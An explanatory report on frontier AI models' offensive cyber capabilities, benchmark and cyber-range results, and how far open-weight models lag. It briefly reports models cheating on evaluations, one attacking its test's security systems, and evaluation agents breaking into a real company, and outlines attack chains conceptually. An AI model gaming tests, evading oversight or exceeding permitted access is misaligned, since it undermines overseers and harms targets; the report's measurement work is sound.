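# Frontier AI in cyber attack and cyber defence, and whether authorities should assume the dangerous capabilities are already widely available

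## Cyber attack, cyber defence and the question in dispute

Frontier AI models, the most capable AI models at a given date, can now find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and carry out a break-in across a simulated company network without human help. Security staff use the same abilities to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Governments and AI companies therefore have to decide who should get these models, and when. Some people argue that restrictions are pointless because criminals and hostile states already have models good enough for attacks, or soon will. Others want vetted defenders to get each new model first, so that they can repair as many flaws as possible before attackers catch up. Both arguments use terms from computer security, most of which can be explained with one invented example of a flaw.

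### The life of a flaw

Suppose a company sells a web server, the program that answers when a browser requests a page. One of its programmers adds a feature that lets customers download their invoices. The browser sends a file name, and the server sends back that file from the invoice folder. The programmer forgets that a file name can include the characters for "go up one folder". A visitor who types the right name can therefore read any file on the machine, including the one that holds the password to the customer database.

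This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. It exists from the day the company ships the feature, even if nobody knows about it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, quotes a definition from the US standards body NIST that goes beyond software to include weak security procedures and internal controls, so a default password that nobody changed counts too.

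Two years later someone notices the vulnerability. To use it, they need an *exploit*, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. Here the exploit is a single line of text, the crafted file name. Flaws in browsers and operating systems are usually much harder to exploit. At first the finder can only make the program crash, and an expert has traditionally needed days or weeks to turn a crash into control of the machine.

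The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the company has no fix to offer, but people also use the term in other ways, sometimes without noticing that they mean different things. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* separates six events in the life of a vulnerability: the vendor learns of it, the vendor has a fix ready, users install the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Some people say "zero-day" when the public learned of the flaw before the vendor did, others when the public learned of it before a fix existed. NIST's *zero day attack* entry bases its definition on whether the flaw was previously unknown. The most useful meaning is a vulnerability with no fix available yet, because defenders have nothing to install until a fix exists.

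A criminal who finds the invoice flaw will keep quiet about it, while a researcher will more likely report it to the company and agree to an embargo, a period of silence while the company prepares a fix. An embargo only works if nobody else finds the same flaw in the meantime. The Decoder reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated a five-day embargo with the distributors over a Linux flaw, but third parties who had independently found the flaw broke the embargo within hours.

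The company then publishes a *patch*, software that removes the flaw, and the zero-day becomes an *N-day*, a vulnerability whose fix is public but not installed everywhere. N stands for the number of days since publication. The patch also helps attackers through a technique called patch diffing. They can compare the old version of the server with the new one, see that the company added a few lines rejecting "go up one folder" in the invoice feature, and work out what the flaw allowed. The company can't prevent this, because an attacker can pose as a customer to get the patch.

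Patch diffing used to be slow, which protected customers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws with published fixes took a month or more to exploit. Even a careful vendor leaves a gap during which attackers can read a fix that users cannot yet install. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, and for the Firefox fixes studied in the paper, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in the public source code and the release that delivered it to users.

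A flaw stays on a machine until the operator installs the patch, and some operators never do. The vendor may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, or the operator may decide that an update is too risky for equipment that has to keep running. CERT/CC thinks operators make that choice more often with safety-critical and industrial systems than in ordinary offices. Security practitioners call a flaw that is never patched a "forever day".

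### The steps of an attack

Few attackers break in just to read one file. Exploiting the invoice flaw would only be the start of an *attack chain*, the sequence of steps from first contact with a network to the attacker's goal.

Attackers first need access. In the UK, 88% of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent deceptive messages (phishing), misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service, according to the annual report of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as covered in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The invoice flaw is an example of the first method. Defenders can counter these attacks by taking anything that does not need to be on the internet off it and repairing the rest quickly. The NCSC now advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days,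 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Next the attacker looks for credentials, such as passwords and login tokens. In the invented case, the exploit yields the database password directly. An intruder with a valid login can enter that system without another exploit and looks much like an employee. Defenders respond by using logins that an intruder cannot easily copy, such as passkeys, tightly limiting what each account can open, and adding extra protection for administrators.

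Once the attacker has a login, they move from the web server to other machines, collecting more credentials on the way. A defender can divide the network so that the web server has no route to, say, the payroll system. Monitoring matters most at this stage, because a web server that suddenly starts logging in to other computers is unusual enough for someone watching to notice.

Finally the attacker reaches the goal, which may be to copy data, encrypt it and demand a ransom, or stop a physical process. At this stage the defender benefits from having prepared tested backups, a rehearsed plan, and a way to cut off the affected machines while essential services keep running.

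The attacker has to complete all of these steps, so the defender can stop the attack at any of them. A company that missed the patch may still catch the intruder after they have moved through two more machines. But that depends on detection and response, which many tests of AI models leave out.

### The same work, with and without permission

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems. The glossary of Risk Based Prioritization, a guide to managing vulnerabilities, describes penetration testing as simulating cyber attacks to identify vulnerabilities and assess security measures. A tester who suspects the invoice flaw sends the server the same crafted file name that a criminal would, and the server responds in the same way. Unlike a criminal, the tester has an agreement with the owner on which systems are in scope, and reports the result so that the owner can repair the flaw.

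Defenders often need to write exploits, the dangerous part of the work, as well as find flaws. A large company may have thousands of suspected flaws, and a working exploit is the clearest proof that one of them needs prompt attention. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, gives the example of Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure. Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on its own live code. The model chained minor bugs together and wrote test code to check whether an attacker could use them.

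Misuse is hard to limit because the code does not show whether the system's owner has given the tester permission. An AI company that receives a request for an exploit often cannot tell this from the request alone, but it can look at the account's history or ask who the customer is.

### What a language model adds

A chatbot that only answers questions can explain patch diffing, but it becomes far more useful to a hacker of either kind once it has tools. A program around the model, usually called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back as text. The model can then read code, write a test, run it, read the error message and try something else, and it can continue for hours.

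Experiments by Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic show the loop working on N-days. They took 18 patches to the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. They gave each model the text of the patch, the versions of the program before and after it, a command line and a text editor, but no internet access. The first task was to crash the old version but not the new one, which proves that the model has found the right flaw. The second was to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file that ordinary web-page code cannot reach. Mythos Preview produced 14 crashes and 8 exploits, the first exploit in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, produced 11 crashes but only 2 exploits, so the models differed most in turning crashes into exploits. Mythos Preview also worked without source code. It used compiled Windows programs to build 8 exploits that gave an ordinary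 user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each in model use.

Repetition by itself helps an attacker. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview produced the crash in every trial for 7 of the flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so for one. An attacker working on a private copy of the software can tolerate a much lower success rate, because one success is enough and nobody sees the failures.

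The evidence is thinner for attacks inside somebody else's network, where failures can set off alarms. The hardest public test so far comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a *cyber range*, a simulated network built to test attackers or defenders, in which AISI had not deliberately planted a route to the goal. The two OpenAI models started without a login and took administrative control of the research systems in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, and the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The range had automated protection on its machines but no staff or AI responding to the intrusion,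 and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Both sets of tests ran with the models' safeguards off. The gain in finding flaws and writing exploits is well supported, at least for the kinds of software that Anthropic tested. The same confidence is not warranted for the other steps of an attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign still needs someone to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

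### Open-weight and closed models

Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans that limit misuse of a model. Whether they last depends on how the developer releases the model.

Users reach a *closed model* only through an interface that its developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix safeguards that users have bypassed, and withdraw the model. OpenAI apply stricter limits to accounts that they assess as higher risk. They report that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still got through Astra's safeguards. Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 model for every customer in June 2026, days after launch, when a US order barred foreign nationals from using it. Developers can also choose their customers from the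 start. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have limited access to some of their strongest cyber models to give defenders time.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that release permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, because copies run on private machines. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help much, since users with the parameters can train the refusals away. Often the model refuses little to begin with. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the Chinese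 model GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular. It completed three at least once, using a foothold in one application to reach internal services and then working across several machines to get the data.

This permanence can also help defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data or details of its security weaknesses to anyone, and no company or government can switch the model off, an assurance Fable 5's customers did not have.

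### Three questions

Much of the argument over prohibition runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Whether adversaries have the capability is a question of fact, and the answer depends on the adversary and the step of the attack chain. A gang that can write exploits with a downloaded model may still be unable to use that model to run a whole intrusion.

Whether restricting a closed model would keep dangerous capabilities from attackers depends on what they can already download. The restriction achieves nothing against someone who can download an equally good model, but it may delay attackers by months if no such model is available yet.

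Whether authorities should plan as if adversaries had the dangerous capabilities depends as much on the consequences of being wrong as on the facts. It can make sense to plan this way while doubting that adversaries have them. Similarly, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of six agencies tell organisations to assume that breaches will occur.

In July 2026 the answer depended on the decision being made. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose parameters were about to become public, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) report that it never ran code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the flaws. So, as far as public tests show, an attacker who depended on downloadable models did not have that capability. Restricting the closed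 models could keep it from such an attacker, though perhaps only for weeks. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark it wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, however, and one benchmark covers only part of hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still finds that lag on a broader index. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old servers should nonetheless have planned in July as if attackers already had the capability, because they were likely to get it before the work was finished. CyberScoop quote a similar argument from the US congressman Andrew Garbarino, who wanted federal agencies and infrastructure operators to get American frontier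 models without delay because China was only months or perhaps weeks behind.

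## What counts as a dangerous cyber capability, and how it is measured

Whether Chinese models are months behind American ones depends on how capability is measured. The Chrome tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 measured only exploit writing. A model can be very good at writing exploits and still fail to find its way through a company's network, or set off an alarm within ten minutes.

### Four abilities

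Dangerous cyber capability can be divided into four abilities: finding a flaw, exploiting it, carrying out an attack chain, and doing so against defenders who respond. Given the web server with the invoice flaw, a model might spot the programmer's mistake, write the line of text that exploits it, and go on to take over the whole network. It might even do this while a security team watches the logs, closes the accounts it has stolen and cuts off the machines it has reached.

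A model that finds flaws may not be able to exploit them. Opus 4.8, for example, crashed Firefox through 11 flaws but built only 2 exploits. Even a working exploit may achieve less than an attacker wants. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gives two examples from its tests of the OpenAI model. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a zero-day that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, but the flaw does not give anyone control of the phone. Astra also ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the machine. A real attacker would have needed another exploit to get past the sandbox.

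An attack chain also requires planning. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often write code or analyse a network well, then fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Reliability also matters more in a long chain. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one, with no retries, it finishes the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real models can retry, so the actual odds are more complicated, but a small gain on single steps can still turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

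Irregular tested two OpenAI models on single tasks and on whole scenarios, and the average success rates show how far the abilities can diverge.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Whole attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

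Sol, the older model, completed most of the single tasks but only about a quarter of its scenario attempts. Evasion (getting past security tools unnoticed) barely changed between the two models while everything else improved, so a model can get better at writing exploits without getting much better at avoiding detection.

The abilities also don't always build on one another. An intruder with a stolen password can carry out a whole attack without writing an exploit, and some models may be better at such attacks than at finding new flaws.

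### The cyber time horizon

Single tasks are the easiest to test, because a tester can run many of them and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The AI Security Institute's early tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

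A figure like 73% depends on how hard the tasks are. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also records how long each task takes a human expert, and uses this to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble AISI's tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself can work.

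AISI then fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

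AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time is based on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for the same period.

The length of the horizon is much less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI would have needed longer tasks to find the length at which its success rate falls to 80%.

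AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without a limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one. An attacker can pay for more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times that limit, in the AISI test it later solved. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with one of these models, but the doubling time is still good evidence that ability on self-contained tasks was growing fast.

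Cheating can inflate scores, because testers who don't review what the model did can mistake a shortcut for a solution. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI used some very hard exploit tasks to test whether a model would attack the security systems surrounding the test instead of doing the work. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

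### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag challenges also left out much of what a real attacker faces. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring as reasons for building cyber ranges.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

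In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models that each finish about half the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

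Better evidence comes from Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that the April version got stuck in the office computing part of the test range, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

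AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. But The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

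### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, a US security company. The designers tried to leave no flaws in it, whereas in The Last Ones they had planted some for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had been through a security design review and threat modelling, in which designers work out how somebody might attack a system. The NCSC helped with the review and found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary relayed by Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

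The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that it has three separate Windows account systems, one each for the corporate network, management and research. Administrator rights in one do not automatically apply in the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

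The models started on a machine loaded with hacking tools, with a network connection but no login. They had no internet access, so they could not look up instructions or download more tools. AISI's only instruction was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research system. A password hash is the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

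GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which also took nearly three times as long, at 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

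GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of doing that, so Astra's success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they do not show how many other networks it could break into.

The most awkward caveat is the misconfigured router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI call this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore weak evidence about getting in from outside. It is better evidence about what happens afterwards, because the models still had to get from having no login to the most powerful account in the research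 system. The Last Ones also began with network access, so the mistake weakens the comparison between the two ranges less than it first seems to. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects password hashes in a machine's memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. Credential Guard does not protect the copies in the central account database, so it is unclear whether switching it off helped the model. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the machines lacked the patches issued since September. A company that patches faster would have been a harder target, but many companies patch more slowly.

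The network was unusual in ways that could have helped or hindered the models. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. A model that can defeat Windows logins on a local network might not be able to defeat a cloud provider's. Zero Energy also had no real users who might open a malicious attachment, and none of the forgotten old servers that real intruders often use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

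AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so a member of the public could not expect the same results from the ordinary product. The safeguards limit who can use the capability, but someone could still use it by getting around them, stealing the model or downloading an equally capable one.

AISI call the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). They mean that the models might do better with larger budgets, better tools or a human to steer them. That is reasonable for this network, but the models might do worse on one with a correctly configured router and a security team.

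### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Test scores alone do not settle which abilities are dangerous enough to need stronger protection. OpenAI draw that line in their Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. They had classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The next level is Critical, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
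- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra at this level, the first model to receive the classification.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published that day was about exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. On this version, Astra ran code of its own choosing much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens.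 It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in a chain of exploits.

OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a full exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full administrator control.

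These are serious results, but they don't quite show that the first criterion for Critical was met. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how much the experts helped. At the time there was even less public evidence for the second criterion, because writing exploits is only part of a complete attack.

Zero Energy provided some of that evidence three months later. AISI gave the models a goal but no method, and they worked out their own attack on a network that its designers had tried to make secure. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the findings supported placing both Astra models at Critical. The case for the classification is therefore stronger than when OpenAI made it, but it still depends on treating a simulated network as a hardened target.

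Critical is also a high bar, because both routes to it require hardened targets. A model far below that bar could still badly harm a small company with an unpatched server. The capability Mythos Preview showed on The Last Ones in April would already have been enough to endanger some businesses. Whether "the dangerous capability" has spread to criminals therefore depends on which targets are meant.

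### Whether Irregular and AISI disagree

Irregular's main test of Astra, FrontierCyber, seems at first to contradict AISI. It gives a model real, current software or hardware and an objective, with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One success was an exploit that worked even on the latest release of a widely used database system and would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. But Astra failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

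The two findings are compatible because "hardened" refers to different things in each. AISI hardened a network of many machines and services, and the models could look for a weakness in any of them or in the connections between them. In FrontierCyber, a model has to achieve a set objective against a particular product, and if that product is very well made, the model may have no weaker target to attack instead.

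Failure is also weaker evidence that a model lacks ability when a test has no planted flaws, because nobody knows whether a solution exists. Some of the Elite challenges may have no flaw that anyone could find in a reasonable time. Irregular's difficulty categories are also predictions, and they were not very accurate for these models. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

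Irregular's conclusion is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's assessments, in which Astra broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts may have given the model more time or direction, or Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened". Without more detail from both companies, it seems safest to say that Astra can defeat some well-protected products and fails against many others.

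### Defenders who respond

Neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones had a security team defending it. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests of attacking ability should include active defenders. AISI said much the same in April and promised ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

The best public evidence on stealth so far is Irregular's evasion score of 52%, but it comes from short, separate tasks. Haigh said that Zero Energy gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. These attacks would be detectable, but that only helps if somebody reacts in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median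 run lasted 15.4 hours, which gives a team that watches its network around the clock a fair chance to intervene, but a company with a single administrator who works office hours might not notice an overnight attack until the next morning.

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI say that Astra was not involved, so other models already had enough skill to compromise a real organisation. The intrusion shows that these abilities work outside simulations, though one case is not enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

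AISI plan to repair Zero Energy's router and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That should show whether the models can get in without help. Measuring whether they can stay in after being detected will require a range with active defences.

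## What "widely available" means, and how far the capability has spread

People who call an AI capability "widely available" sometimes mean only that customers can buy it from its developer, and sometimes that criminals already use it every week. A restriction that works in one case may be useless in the other.

### Five degrees of availability

| Degree | Who can use the capability | Examples from 2026 |
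|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | The developer's staff and the testers they invite | Mythos Preview before April |
| Vetted users | Organisations that the developer has approved | Mythos Preview from April, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Public, with safeguards | Any customer, within the developer's limits | GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 |
| Downloadable | Anyone with enough computing power | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4-Pro |
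| Routine criminal use | Criminals, as an ordinary part of their work | No clear case for the strongest abilities |

The same model can be available to different degrees. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with safeguards, and also offered it to vetted security teams as Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a second tier, Daybreak Red, which offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for security work. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for select Red customers, in a post that Mediafax reproduces.

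A capability can also move down the table quickly. In early April, only Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and only organisations approved by Anthropic could use that model. By 12 August, when CAISI updated its joint assessment with AISI, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had completed it too. It therefore took about four months for a downloadable model to complete the attack, but that model does not do so reliably. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10.

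An attacker who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes at the same precision. An attacker without suitable servers has to rent some, or pay a company that hosts the model and could watch what its customers do. This is an obstacle for a teenager, though a ransomware gang could probably manage it.

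Outsiders know least about the models that laboratories have not released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks it "quite possible" that Chinese developers privately have very good models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, makes the same point about American laboratories in Mediafax. Published comparisons cover only the models that testers can access, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than those comparisons indicate.

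### AISI's measurement of the lag

The *lag* is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight model. AISI measured it in July 2026 by giving both kinds of model the same tests. For each open-weight model, it identified the closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

The main test had 70 narrow tasks, each covering a skill such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and 8 call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

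GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. When AISI ran similar internal tests on open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

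Open-weight models were further behind on cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes only GLM-5.2, and the range reflects two kinds of test rather than a margin of error. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on The Last Ones.

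AISI gave the ranges less weight because it had only a few of them. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they could not keep a long job on track. If long jobs are the obstacle, the gap could close sooner, because developers have commercial reasons to train models for long jobs of every kind, and that training could also improve their hacking.

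AISI think their tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because they made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved taking apart compiled programs, and AISI then asked again.

The biggest limitation is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the closed models of February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI said its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

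American tests of the same model match AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. A year earlier, CAISI had found the opposite pattern, with DeepSeek V3.1 furthest behind in software engineering and cyber. Chinese developers may have caught up faster in hacking than in most other subjects, but two models from different companies are weak evidence of this.

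### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next test of whether such models could match the April jumps in capability. Most of the evidence from AISI and CAISI's July tests came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit for any of them.

ExploitBench gives a model partial credit for each stage of an attack it completes: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and changing its memory, controlling what the program does next, and finally running code of the model's own. Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing the last stage on a single flaw, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The early stages are of little use to an attacker who needs to take over a computer,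 so the difference in practical value was larger than these scores imply.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Step 17 is less than halfway in terms of effort, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps in AISI's April tests, which suggests that Kimi K3 lags by about five months on this range.

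The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. Irregular later ran the model on its own servers and reached a similar conclusion. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had done so. But Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of challenges on real products.

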